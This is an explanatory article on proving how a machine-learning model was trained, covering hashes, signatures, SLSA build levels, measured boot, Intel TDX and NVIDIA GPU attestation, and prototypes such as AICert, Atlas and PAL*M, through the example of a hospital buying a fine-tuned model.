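# Certified secure model trainers: proving how a machine-learning model was made by training it in an attested environment

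## How a model's origin can be proved

A certified secure model trainer is a service that trains machine-learning models on computers whose software outsiders can check, and that delivers each finished model with a signed record of the code, data and settings that produced it. Outsiders check the software remotely through hardware attestation, in which the machine sends a message identifying the software it loaded, signed with a key rooted in a chip. "Certified" means that a named body has examined the trainer's software and operation and has published a description of a correct installation. Nobody appears to run such a service at full scale yet, although there are scattered research prototypes, specifications and partial deployments.

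Developers make many claims about how they trained their models. OpenAI's model card for GPT-5 describes filtering that reduces personal information in the training data, and the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document where their data came from and how they cleaned it. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026), in *ExclaveFL*, observe that developers offer no proof of these claims, and that customers and regulators accept them based on the developer's reputation.

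### What training does

A model consists of code, which lays out a sequence of computations, and weights, the numbers that those computations use. Training sets the weights. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes the model's predictions, measures how far they fall from the targets (the "loss") and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Then it takes the next batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one such step as a function:

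f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁)

Here θ stands for the weights, d for the batch of data, and s for the running averages and other values that the update rule carries from one step to the next. A large run applies this function many thousands of times. The inputs to the whole run are the code, the data, the settings (how large each shift is, how many passes over the data) and a random seed, a number from which the program derives its random choices, such as the order of the examples. The output is a file of weights, which is about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each.

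A model's file does not record what was used to train it. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), compares training to a software build, in which the datasets, model code and training framework are the ingredients and the model is the finished package. But a model is harder to inspect than a compiled program, which a patient engineer can reverse-engineer. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its billions of weights, and testing covers only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Some statistical tests can detect traces of training data, because models tend to overfit examples used recently in training. However, according to *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking outsourced training, tests that look only at such traces or at final behaviour can miss deviations from the agreed procedure.

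The evidence therefore has to come from outside the file. Software engineers call this evidence provenance, a record of the process and inputs used to make an artifact.

### A hospital's model and who might tamper with it

Suppose a hospital group buys a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) from a contractor. The contractor downloaded an existing model from a model hub, a website where developers share models, and fine-tuned it, which means continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The dataset was 50,000 medical records, and the contractor ran the training on graphics processors (GPUs) rented from a cloud company.

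The hospital group receives a file. It would like to know that the contractor started from the base model named in the contract, that all 50,000 records went in and nothing else did, that the agreed step for removing patients' names ran first, and that the file on its own server is the one the training produced. Several parties are in a position to make one of those things false:

- The model hub, or someone who has broken into it, can alter the base model before the contractor downloads it, or the finished model before the hospital does. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe several shared models from 2023 and early 2024 that carried code for stealing data or opening a way into the user's machine.
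- The cloud operator's staff control the physical machines and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. Guo and colleagues count malicious administrators and hypervisors among the privileged attackers that a secure training system has to withstand.
- An insider at the contractor can slip in extra data. Many training libraries let an operator feed new data or code into a run that is already under way, as Chaudhuri and colleagues note. The insider can also wait and swap the weights after training ends but before anyone publishes them.
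- An outside intruder can attack the training software without touching the model. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders planted malicious code in the update process of a network product and so gained entry to thousands of companies and the US government.
- The contractor can cheat its own customer. It might train on 20,000 records and bill for 50,000, or skip the cleaning step because it costs money.

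The contractor is the hardest of these to guard against because they don't need to break in. Liu and Sharma assume this opponent in their design, a trainer who controls the training script, the data pipeline, the memory and the storage.

### Running the training again

Training the model a second time with the contractor's code, data, settings and seed, then comparing the two files, is an obvious check but a poor one. Some of the reasons apply to the hospital more than others.

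The cost of repeating the training matters less here than usual, because the hospital group could probably afford to repeat its fine-tuning on 50,000 records. It could not afford to repeat the base model's original training, so that part of the history would stay unchecked. Original training is a much larger job. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 1.61-billion-parameter language model occupied 48 GPUs for 29.5 days, and repeating the whole run the same way would take the same GPU time.

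A bigger problem with a rerun is that the contractor must reveal everything, including a training method that it may regard as its main asset. The records are confidential too, and a second hospital that later buys the same model may have no right to see them. Liu and Sharma designed their scheme partly so that a verifier, the party that checks the evidence, could learn what data went into a model without learning the training method.

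Rounding can also make a repeated training run give a different result. Computers hold most real numbers only approximately and round after each operation, so the order of a sum affects the answer. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) comes to 0, because the format cannot represent −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip. Donaghy and colleagues also note that some hardware computes a × b + c with one rounding and some with two, and that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw different sequences of random numbers from the same seed. Training frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but it covers only repeated runs on the same machine in the same environment. A discrepancy may begin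 in the last bits of a single number and then affect every later step.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, is based on the broader point that two honest runs from different random starting weights produce different but equally valid results, so a verifier has no single correct answer to compare against. This objection is weaker in the hospital's case because fine-tuning starts from the base model's fixed weights and the contractor can disclose its seed, but differences between chips are still a problem.

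So a mismatch does not show that the contractor cheated. Accepting a near match is also risky. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough for an attacker to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

A developer can make a training run exactly repeatable by planning for it from the start. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn fixed the order of every sum so that different chips round identically. Anyone can replay a single step of their run on ordinary hardware and get the same bits. The run cost about five times as much as one in an optimized version of PyTorch, a widely used training framework. They also published the entire dataset, which a hospital could not do with patient records.

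### Hashes and signatures

A buyer who cannot repeat the training needs a record of it that nobody can alter without being detected. Two standard cryptographic tools make this possible.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 hexadecimal characters whether the input is a one-page contract or 16 gigabytes of weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a hash algorithm secure in its Secure Hash Standard if nobody can feasibly find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages with the same digest. Changing one bit of one weight will almost certainly change the digest, so a digest can identify a file's exact contents. The contract can specify the base model by its digest, and anyone with a copy of the model can recompute the digest and check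 that it matches.

But anyone can compute a digest, including the person who swapped the file. If the hub replaces both the weights and the digest printed beside them, the hospital will find that they match and won't detect the swap.

A digital signature solves that problem. The signer holds two mathematically linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a file, the signer computes its digest and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature fits the file. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a signature that passes this check assures them that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence and that the signer cannot easily disown it later, which would matter to a hospital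 in a dispute with its contractor.

Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies it can sign as its owner. They also depend on the hospital having the right public key. A valid signature is not evidence that the signed content is true.

### Three kinds of claim

A signer can sign much more than a digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry-backed Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sorts claims about models into three kinds. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A", where A is the signer.

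| Kind of claim | What A states | Example from the hospital's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Model X has this digest | The contractor states the digest of the weights it delivered |
| Provenance | Process P, run on inputs I, produced model X | The contractor states that a particular version of its script, run on the named base model and the 50,000 records, produced those weights |
| Property | Model X has property P | The contractor states that the model answers 91% of a fixed set of clinical questions correctly |

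The hospital can check the integrity claim by recomputing the digest. This detects any change that a dishonest hub, or anyone else, makes to the finished file after the contractor has signed it. CoSAI distinguishes a claim signed when training ends from the same claim signed at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between. The hospital can also check the property claim by putting the same questions to the model.

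The buyer has no comparable way to check the provenance claim. What went into training cannot be determined from the weights, and rerunning the training proves little, so the claim is only as reliable as A. CoSAI acknowledges this. In its scheme, the buyer decides whether to trust A, and trusts A less after discovering a false claim. This rule is sensible in a market with many repeat sellers, but it gives little protection to a hospital group that buys one model from one contractor and might never discover that the claim was false.

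### Two meanings of "attestation"

In CoSAI's formula, "attested" refers to a signature on a statement. The word also has a quite different meaning in computer security, and the two are easy to confuse.

The *Software attestations* page of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for secure software builds, defines a software attestation as an authenticated statement about a piece of software. The statement spells out what is being claimed, and the signature shows only who made it. This is an improvement on a bare signature on a file, which carries a single bit of meaning that the signer and recipient have to agree on beforehand, such as "we built this" or "we tested this". All three of CoSAI's claims are attestations in this sense, or, more plainly, signed statements.

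In the other sense, a computer produces evidence about itself. *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, divides the work among three roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier appraises it using a policy and a set of expected values, and the relying party acts on the result. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system sends electronic health records only to systems known to be in a good state. In the hospital's purchase, the attester would be the rented GPU server, and whoever holds the 50,000 records could withhold them until the server had shown that it was running the agreed training software. This is hardware attestation, at least when the evidence relies on a key in a chip. Evidence from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that the processor isolates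 from the machine's operator, relies on such a key.

The difference matters most when the buyer suspects the contractor, who can sign any statement it likes. If the hardware works as designed, the contractor cannot get a chip's signature for software that the machine never loaded. To know which software was loaded, the buyer then relies on the chip's manufacturer and on how well the chip protects its key, rather than on the contractor's word.

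Hardware attestation alone does not prove where a model came from. Guo and colleagues point out that the evidence typically describes the software in memory at deployment, often before the datasets are available. It does not show which records the program later read or which weights it wrote. To prove this too, the attested software has to compute digests of the data and the weights during the run and include them in a signed statement that a verifier can trace back to the chip.

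## What a certified trainer would have to guarantee

"Secure", "attested" and "certified" describe different properties of a trainer. A trainer can be secure without being attested, and attested without being certified.

A trainer is secure if nobody can change a training run, or the record of it, except through the agreed procedure. Suppose the hospital's contractor trains on its own machines in a locked room with no network connection, and two employees must approve every change to the training script. This setup could be very secure, but the hospital group cannot check. Google's internal controls leave outsiders in a similar position. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a policy under which production software has to come from an "approved build system" and no single employee can change the code alone. Google decides which systems to approve, and an outsider has to take its word that the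 policy was in force. When Google (2025) announced a tool for signing models, it made the tool's guarantee conditional: "Assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

A trainer is attested if it runs inside a TEE and ties its inputs and output weights to a quote, the signed message that hardware attestation produces. A quote contains measurements, which are hashes of the loaded software, and a small field that the running software can fill. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype of this kind, built on Intel and NVIDIA chips. Its evidence identifies, by hash, the program that ran, the data it read and the weights it wrote. The evidence doesn't show whether the program is trustworthy or well written, because the chip also signs the measurements of faulty programs, so an attested trainer can still be insecure. The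 Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes a related demonstration, which binds the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its outputs using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores measurements of what a computer has loaded. No outside body appears to have certified either system.

A trainer is certified if it is attested and a named body has examined its software and operation and published its reference values, which are the measurements a correct installation should produce. The hospital group can then compare the quote with the published values instead of judging the program. A certified trainer can still be insecure if the examiners overlooked a flaw.

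### What SLSA asks of a build platform

Software engineers have already written requirements for a similar service. If training is like a software build, a trainer is like a build platform, and the SLSA specification grades build platforms. The Build track of the current version, 1.2, has three levels.

Level 1 requires the platform to generate provenance automatically, stating who built the software, by what process and from which main input. The provenance can be unsigned, and SLSA describes it as trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform rather than a developer's own workstation has to generate the provenance and sign it, so that a buyer can detect tampering after the build. Level 3 addresses tampering during the build and gives the platform two further duties:

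- It has to prevent runs from influencing one another, even when they belong to the same project. Each run gets a fresh environment, and no run may alter another's memory or plant false entries in a cache that another run uses. The platform may not open a channel for remote influence unless the provenance records every interaction through it.
- It has to keep the key that signs the provenance out of reach of the user's build steps. The control plane, the part of the platform that starts each run and writes its provenance, also has to generate or verify nearly every field of the provenance itself.

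These duties would protect the hospital from several attackers. An intruder who stole the contractor's upload password could not produce a valid record for a model they had swapped in, and another customer of the same platform could not access the training run.

They would do much less against the contractor, who writes the build steps. SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters, such as a dataset's name, but only a best effort at listing the files the run fetched, so the record could name the dataset without specifying its exact contents. SLSA also lets the user's steps supply the output's digest, so a step could download weights from somewhere else and declare them the result. And a level 3 build may use a machine outside the platform's trust boundary, where a training job could do all its arithmetic.

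These gaps in SLSA are deliberate. Level 3 only ensures that "a well-intentioned build runs securely", and SLSA does not cover producers who set out to make malicious software. A certified trainer needs stricter rules because its own customer may cheat, but those rules will be hard to meet. Chaudhuri and colleagues report that even the existing higher levels are difficult for models, since training is long, resource-intensive and hard to isolate.

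### The draft for attested build environments

Even at level 3, the buyer has to trust the platform's machines. SLSA's draft *Build Environment track* would let outsiders check them. It covers the build image, which is the template the platform uses to start a virtual machine, and the build agent, which is the platform's program that runs the user's steps inside that machine.

| Draft level | What the platform has to check | Whose machines the buyer still has to trust |
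|---|---|---|
| 1 | The signed provenance of the build image | The build platform's and the cloud company's |
| 2 | A quote from the cloud's hypervisor, compared with signed reference values for the bootloader, kernel, root filesystem and build agent | The cloud company's |
| 3 | A quote from the hardware that also covers the hypervisor | The chip maker's hardware, and less of the cloud company's software |

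At levels 2 and 3, the build agent also signs a statement that ties the quote to one build. This makes it harder to present evidence from a clean machine as evidence about a build that ran elsewhere. At every level, the buyer must still trust the control plane and the software in the image.

In practice, level 3 requires a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, using technology such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. A CVM protects against an intruder with a cloud administrator's credentials, but not against physical attacks on the hardware, side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) or flaws in the software that is meant to be in the image.

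According to the draft, level 3 gives evidence of integrity for the environment's whole lifetime. But it only requires measurements before the build starts. After that, integrity depends on the TEE protecting the machine's memory. SLSA mentions hardware-attested checks during the build as an idea for a possible level 4. Such checks would be more useful for training than for most software builds, because training takes much longer.

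SLSA had not adopted its *Build Environment track* by early October 2026. The track was in the working draft but not in version 1.2, which was still the current release, and SLSA's *Current activities* page warns that the requirements are "subject to significant change". A proposed rewrite of the track would put the results of the environment checks into the final provenance, so that a buyer would find them in one place, but the October draft did not include this change. The draft also had no provisions for GPUs, and its heading on distributed builds, which would cover a job spread over many machines, had only the word "TODO" under it.

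### Requirements from two training prototypes

Two research groups have written requirements with training in mind. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, designed a system that records each stage of a model's life, from data preparation to deployment, and tested a prototype by fine-tuning two kinds of model. They set seven requirements:

- R1: verifiers can detect tampering with a dataset or model.
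- R2: every transformation of a model produces an authenticated record.
- R3: verifiers can detect stages that someone skipped, reordered or ran without authority.
- R4: the system isolates the training strongly from outsiders.
- R5: the owners of data and models control who can see them.
- R6: the system works with any training pipeline.
- R7: it adds little computation and storage.

Chantasantitam and colleagues require PAL\*M to be efficient (R1), secure (R2), scalable to large numbers of provers and verifiers (R3) and versatile enough to cover many kinds of property and hardware (R4). A prover is whoever runs the training and wants to prove something about it. "Secure" means that a malicious prover cannot generate false attestations.

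Only five of these eleven requirements, the first four for Atlas and the security requirement for PAL\*M, concern whether the record is true. The others concern confidentiality or whether the system would be practical to use. PAL\*M's security requirement is broad because its threat model includes an adversary who controls the host machine, including its disk and hypervisor. Atlas's third requirement is the one that would help the hospital group find out whether the contractor removed patients' names before training.

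### Seven guarantees

The SLSA levels and the two prototypes together suggest seven guarantees that a trainer should give a buyer who does not trust the contractor.

1. Known code. The buyer can tell exactly which software ran, from the firmware up to the training script.
2. Every input recorded. The record identifies everything that could have affected the weights. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) include training scripts, library versions, optimizer settings, batch size, random seeds and the type of accelerator and its drivers in their list of what to record. The base model and the dataset belong there too, by digest and not just by name.
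3. No interference during the run. Nobody, including the machine's operator, can alter the training in progress or feed in data that the record omits. This has happened at a large company. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, cite reporting from October 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training run.
4. Output bound to the run. The trainer computes the digest of the weights itself, before they leave the TEE.
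5. Protected keys. Only the trainer's own attestation mechanism can use the signing key. In Atlas, the TEE generates the key, so no employee ever has to handle it. Employees do lose such things: Meiklejohn and colleagues mention 1,681 leaked access tokens that researchers found for Hugging Face, the model hub.
6. Fresh evidence. The quote belongs to this run and not to an earlier one. A request to PAL\*M can include a challenge, a value that the requester chooses anew each time, and nobody could have put that value into an old quote.
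7. Retained records. The evidence stays available for as long as people rely on the model. Atlas keeps its records in a transparency log, a public append-only record in which anyone can detect later changes. The hospital might need them years later, when the contractor no longer exists.

This list omits confidentiality, which the hospital also needs, because it is separate from the accuracy of the record. A trainer can leak patient data during the run and still produce an accurate record, or keep the data secret and record the wrong dataset.

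### The argument from the record to the weights

The hospital group wants to conclude that the weights on its server are the output of a particular program on particular inputs. That conclusion needs five premises, and each one excludes a way of cheating:

1. The hardware is genuine and ran the expected software. Otherwise the contractor could write a program for an ordinary computer that imitates a TEE.
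2. Only that software wrote the weights. Otherwise an operator could overwrite them in memory just before the trainer computed their digest.
3. The record contains a digest of every input. Otherwise the run could fetch a few hundred poisoned examples on top of the 50,000 records that the hospital knows about.
4. The recorded digest is the digest of the delivered weights. Otherwise the contractor could train one model honestly and deliver another.
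5. Only that environment could have signed the record. Otherwise the contractor could copy the key and sign an account of a run that never took place.

If all five are true, the conclusion follows. It is about one past run, so nobody has to reproduce the weights, and the rounding differences that make a repeated run hard to interpret don't matter.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The hospital can establish the fourth by itself, by hashing the file it received, but it relies on the chip manufacturer for the first. The second and third depend partly on the TEE, which keeps outsiders away from the memory, and partly on the trainer's own code. A TEE cannot stop a program from downloading finished weights and presenting them as the result of training, or from opening a data file without hashing it. The measurement of such a program is the same whether or not it used the loophole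 in a particular run, so someone has to read the code to find the loophole. Someone also has to read the code to check the fifth premise, which can fail even on perfect hardware if the program carelessly writes its private key to a log file.

Every customer brings a different training script, so if the script were part of the examined software, someone would have to examine the trainer again for each customer. A fixed trainer program that records the script as another input and restricts what the script can access would be more practical. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe something like this, called an "execution sandbox". Each job comes with a manifest of its inputs and outputs, and the sandbox blocks access to everything else and records what the job reads and writes. They add that an organisation would have to make all its teams work this way, which would be a big change because much training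 consists of ad hoc steps that no central configuration records.

The hospital group, or someone it trusts, still has to read the script and compare it with the contract, because the sandbox does not ensure that the script follows the contract. A script could accept all 50,000 records and then ignore 30,000 of them, and the record of the training run would still be true.

### What certification adds

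The certifier's main job is to search the trainer's source code for ways to write weights without training, read data without recording it, or get at the signing key. SLSA calls this kind of review "difficult and expensive manual work" and recommends concentrating it on a small number of shared platforms. Once an engineer has approved a platform, software can check everything the platform signs. A hospital group buying one model could hardly justify such a review, but a certifier could spread the cost over all of a trainer's customers.

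The certifier reads source code, but the quote contains a hash of the compiled image. The certifier can connect the two by compiling the source and checking whether the result matches the image bit for bit. SLSA calls a build that passes this check reproducible. Reproducibility is much easier to achieve for the trainer's software than for the training, because rounding differences between chips don't affect compiling, though some builds are still hard to reproduce. SLSA also warns that several independent rebuilders add little if they all run the same vulnerable pipeline. If the trainer's developer can't make the build reproducible, the certifier has to rely on signed provenance from the platform that built the image.

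The certifier then publishes the reference values. Both prototypes depend on the honesty of whoever does this. In PAL\*M, the verifier consults a "trusted authority", such as Intel or NVIDIA. Those companies can state the correct measurements for their own firmware, but they have no particular knowledge of what a correct training program looks like. Spoczynski and colleagues keep the expected values in the transparency log, assume that its operator keeps them accurate, and expect some model vendors to operate such logs. If the hospital's contractor published the reference values for its own trainer, the hospital would again have to trust the contractor.

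Updates are likely to be the most tiresome part of the work. Because a measurement is a hash, even a one-line security fix changes it, and the hospital's check will fail until the certifier publishes a new value. Under SLSA, certification should happen "on a recurring cadence", and platforms should update often and fix known vulnerabilities promptly. A yearly audit would be too infrequent for monthly releases, so the certifier would have to review each release before it went into service. During each review, the trainer would have to stop work or keep running a version with a known flaw.

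Sometimes the certifier will have to revoke a measurement because someone has found a flaw in the version it approved. Verifiers can easily reject future runs by no longer accepting that measurement, but models already trained with the flawed version are harder to deal with, because nobody may have exploited the flaw. A useful revocation notice would therefore list the versions that had the flaw and what an attacker could have done with it. Buyers could then use the records they kept to find the affected models and decide whether to pay for new training.

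The certifier can also be the weak point. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates confirming the identity of websites. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the response, a system of public append-only logs called Certificate Transparency. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates that should not exist, although the logs do not prevent them from being issued. A certifier of trainers could publish its reference values the same way, so it could not quietly approve a rigged trainer for one customer. Detecting a bad value would take more effort than detecting a bad certificate, though, because someone would have to obtain the source, rebuild the image and find the loophole.

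### Who certifies trainers now

In software security, "certified" doesn't always mean that an outsider has examined the system. SLSA's specification calls for build platforms to be certified and for their operators to publish the results. In its example of a small software team, the people who built the platform certify it themselves. Elsewhere it suggests that a customer could require a vendor "to be SLSA certified by a trusted third-party auditor", which is much closer to what the hospital needs.

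Meiklejohn and colleagues explain that certificates from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, tie a signing key to an online identity that the signer has shown it controls. Such a certificate helps a buyer find out who signed a model, but it includes no assessment of how that person trained it. In Google's white paper, a "trusted builder" is trusted because Google itself has approved it.

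As of October 2026, no scheme seems to certify model trainers and no law seems to require a certified one, although a small national or industry scheme would be easy to miss. Such a scheme might fit into the certification framework in the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* mentions that framework when it discusses attacks on training software. The guidance comes from C2PA, a coalition that writes standards for recording the origin of digital content. A certifier would also need a finished standard to test trainers against. SLSA's draft for build environments is a plausible starting point, but someone would have to extend it to GPUs and to training runs that use many machines.

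## How hardware shows which software is running

The hospital group's argument depends on the hardware being genuine and having run the expected software. Asking the rented machine what it is running proves nothing, because an intruder who controls the operating system can make it return any answer. The record of what ran has to come from a component that the operating system cannot rewrite, and it has to include each program before that program can interfere.

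### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Firmware on the motherboard runs first and loads a bootloader. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel starts everything else, including the training program. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control and sends the hash to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), usually a small chip with its own memory and keys.

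The TPM keeps these hashes in registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a boot register. It can only "extend" the register, which means that the TPM computes

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || joins two strings end to end, "old" is the value already in the register, and "measurement" is the incoming hash. The boot registers start at zero and return to zero only when the machine restarts.

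For example, suppose a toy hash multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits of the result. The measurements are 12 for the bootloader, 45 for the kernel and 30 for the training program.

| Stage measured | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 00 |
| Bootloader (12) | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Kernel (45) | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129 | 29 |
| Training program (30) | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233 | 33 |

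The hospital expects the register to end at 33. If an intruder has altered the kernel so that its measurement is 46, the register holds 30 after the kernel is measured and 40 at the end. The altered kernel can't prevent the 30, because the bootloader measured it before it ran. It could try to bring the register back to 33 by sending a false measurement for the training program. With the toy hash this is easy: 7 × 30 + 23 = 233, so sending 23 leaves the register at 33. With SHA-256, finding such a measurement is infeasible.

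To check the machine, a verifier sends a fresh challenge. The TPM returns the challenge and the register values, signed with an attestation key that never leaves the TPM. This signed message is the TPM's version of a quote. The machine usually also sends a log of the individual measurements, since they can't be worked out from the register values. The verifier recomputes the register values from the log and checks that they match the signed ones.

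The first piece of firmware is a weak point because nothing runs before it to measure it. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that piece.

### AICert, an early trainer built on a TPM

The demonstration that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2024 is a tool called AICert, which the institute developed with a security startup, Mithril Security. It applies measured boot to a training job. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the sequence:

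1. The tool creates a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud from a prepared operating-system image, and the boot process fills registers 0 to 13.
2. It extends register 15 with a hash of its server's certificate and register 14 with hashes of the training inputs.
3. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training program.
4. It extends register 8 with hashes of the output and requests a signed quote of all the registers.

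Mithril Security's *AICert* repository page (2023) gives sample reference values for the boot registers. Register 4 covers the kernel and the files it needs to start. Registers 12 and 13 would record extra kernel options and system extensions, but the image allows neither, so both registers must stay at zero.

AICert also restricts what the training job can access, much like the "execution sandbox" in Google's white paper. Axolotl runs without an outside network connection, so it can't download another model or more data partway through. The firewall rules are part of the measured image, so loosening them changes the value in register 4. The developer has to name the exact versions of the base model and dataset. The sample configuration fine-tunes TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on a small test dataset.

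Publicity for AICert overstated what the tool could do. The Future of Life Institute described the method as relying on cryptography rather than a trusted third party, but Mithril Security's overview lists the cloud provider as trusted. This trust is necessary because the cloud provider supplies AICert's virtual TPM, a software version of the chip. An administrator at that company who can write to the virtual machine's memory could alter the weights during training without changing any boot register. AICert would therefore protect the hospital from the contractor, who only rents the machine, but not from the cloud provider's staff. The institute's article also suggested that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors, but Mithril Security states on the repository page that AICert does not audit code or data for backdoors.

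The institute disclosed other limits. It described fine-tuning as a stand-in for a full training process and wrote that training from scratch would need further development. AICert worked only with publicly available online data, so it could not use patient records, and no third party had audited it.

AICert now looks abandoned. Millet's *AICert v1.0* announced it as a numbered release, but the repository page warns against using it in production. A May 2025 copy of that page dates the last code change to 25 June 2024, four weeks before the institute's article. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeated the warning as of August 2025, and the product page, Mithril Security's *AICert*, offers only a sign-up form for beta testing. The developers had planned to support Azure's confidential GPUs next, which could have reduced the need to trust the cloud operator.

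### Measuring a confidential virtual machine

Intel's version of the confidential virtual machine (CVM) is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). With TDX, the hypervisor still creates the virtual machine and gives it processor time, but it cannot read or change the machine's protected memory. The processor and a small piece of Intel software called the TDX module enforce this together.

Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single program in an "enclave". Chantasantitam and colleagues write that Laminator, a predecessor of their system PAL\*M, kept the whole computation inside such an enclave. They describe this as impractical for large language models, which need GPUs and datasets too big for protected memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) can run an unmodified operating system, so existing training software works in it.

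The hypervisor belongs to the cloud company and could load a doctored image, so a new CVM deserves no trust until it has produced a quote. This takes several steps:

1. The hypervisor chooses an image and asks for a new CVM. The TDX module measures the initial contents as it loads them.
2. The first software in the CVM continues the chain by measuring what it loads next. The results can go into run-time measurement registers, which work by the same extend rule as a TPM's.
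3. The training program fills a 64-byte field with data of its own and requests a report. The processor computes a message authentication code (MAC) over the measurements of the CVM and the TDX module, the run-time registers and the 64-byte field. A MAC is a tag that can be computed or checked only with a secret key, and here the key never leaves the processor.
4. Since an outsider can't check this MAC, the report goes to the quoting enclave, a separate Intel program protected by SGX on the same server. The report passes through the hypervisor on the way. The enclave checks the MAC, so it will reject a report that the hypervisor has altered.
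5. The enclave signs the report's contents with a key whose certificate traces back to Intel. The result is the quote.

The verifier first checks the signature and certificates, then the challenge, which shows whether the quote is fresh. Next it compares the TDX module's measurement with Intel's reference value, and the CVM's measurements with the values the certifier published for the trainer. The quote also contains version numbers for the processor's firmware, so the verifier can refuse a server that lacks security updates.

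The verifier must compare the measurement in the quote with the certifier's reference value, because a valid signature shows only that some program ran on a real Intel chip. If the contractor removes the step that hashes the dataset and runs the altered trainer on a genuine Intel server, the quote will still have a valid signature, but its measurement will differ from the certifier's value.

A successful check mostly shows how the confidential virtual machine started. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that attacks on the running software can leave the attestation evidence unchanged.

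### Evidence from the GPU

Almost all the arithmetic of training happens on the GPU, a separate device with its own memory and firmware. The CVM sends weights and data to the GPU, which returns updated weights. Whoever controls the GPU could therefore control the result, however well the CVM protects the training program.

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential computing mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that each of its newer Blackwell GPUs has a private signing key that is fused into the chip during manufacturing and never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. The GPU uses keys like this to sign its attestation evidence. In PAL\*M, this evidence is a token that describes the driver, the firmware and other settings, and lets the verifier confirm that the GPU is in confidential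 mode.

The contractor might present a genuine token from a GPU that isn't doing the training. An encrypted session between the CVM and the GPU prevents this. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU driver in the CVM and the firmware in the GPU use a protocol called SPDM to agree on a shared secret key when the system starts. Programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. Chantasantitam and colleagues also have the CVM's quote cover the session's setup, so that the evidence ties one attested GPU to one CVM.

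On Hopper GPUs, data then travels through a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary memory that both the CVM and the GPU can reach. The sender encrypts each message before putting it there, and the receiver decrypts it in protected memory. The hypervisor can see the buffer, but it contains only encrypted data. Each message has a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends count the messages, so resending an old one causes an error. Blackwell GPUs can also use a direct encrypted connection that avoids the buffer, if the processor and the installed software support it.

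Without the GPU token, a verifier could receive a perfect CVM quote and still not know any of the following:

- whether the GPU was in confidential mode, or left its memory open to the server's operator
- whether it ran current firmware, or an old version with a known flaw
- whether it was an NVIDIA GPU at all, or something imitating one that returned weights of the attacker's choice

The trainer would hash whatever weights came back, and the buyer would have an accurate digest of a false result.

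Instead of sending the token to the buyer, the trainer's own software could check it and refuse to start if the check fails. The CVM's measurements would then be indirect evidence about the GPU, because the certifier could read the code that makes the check. But keeping the token in the record is safer, because if NVIDIA finds a flaw in a firmware version two years later, the hospital can look up whether its model was trained on an affected GPU.

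NVIDIA also runs a service that checks the GPU's evidence and the CPU's measurements together against reference values. Once both pass, the hospital group could release the decryption key for its records. The service does not replace the certifier. NVIDIA states on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

### What the protection costs

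Measured boot adds very little overhead, because a TPM only stores hashes and signs them. AICert does not slow down training, according to its repository page, which is plausible for the same reason. Confidential computing adds more overhead, because the hardware has to encrypt data moving between the processor, the GPU and memory.

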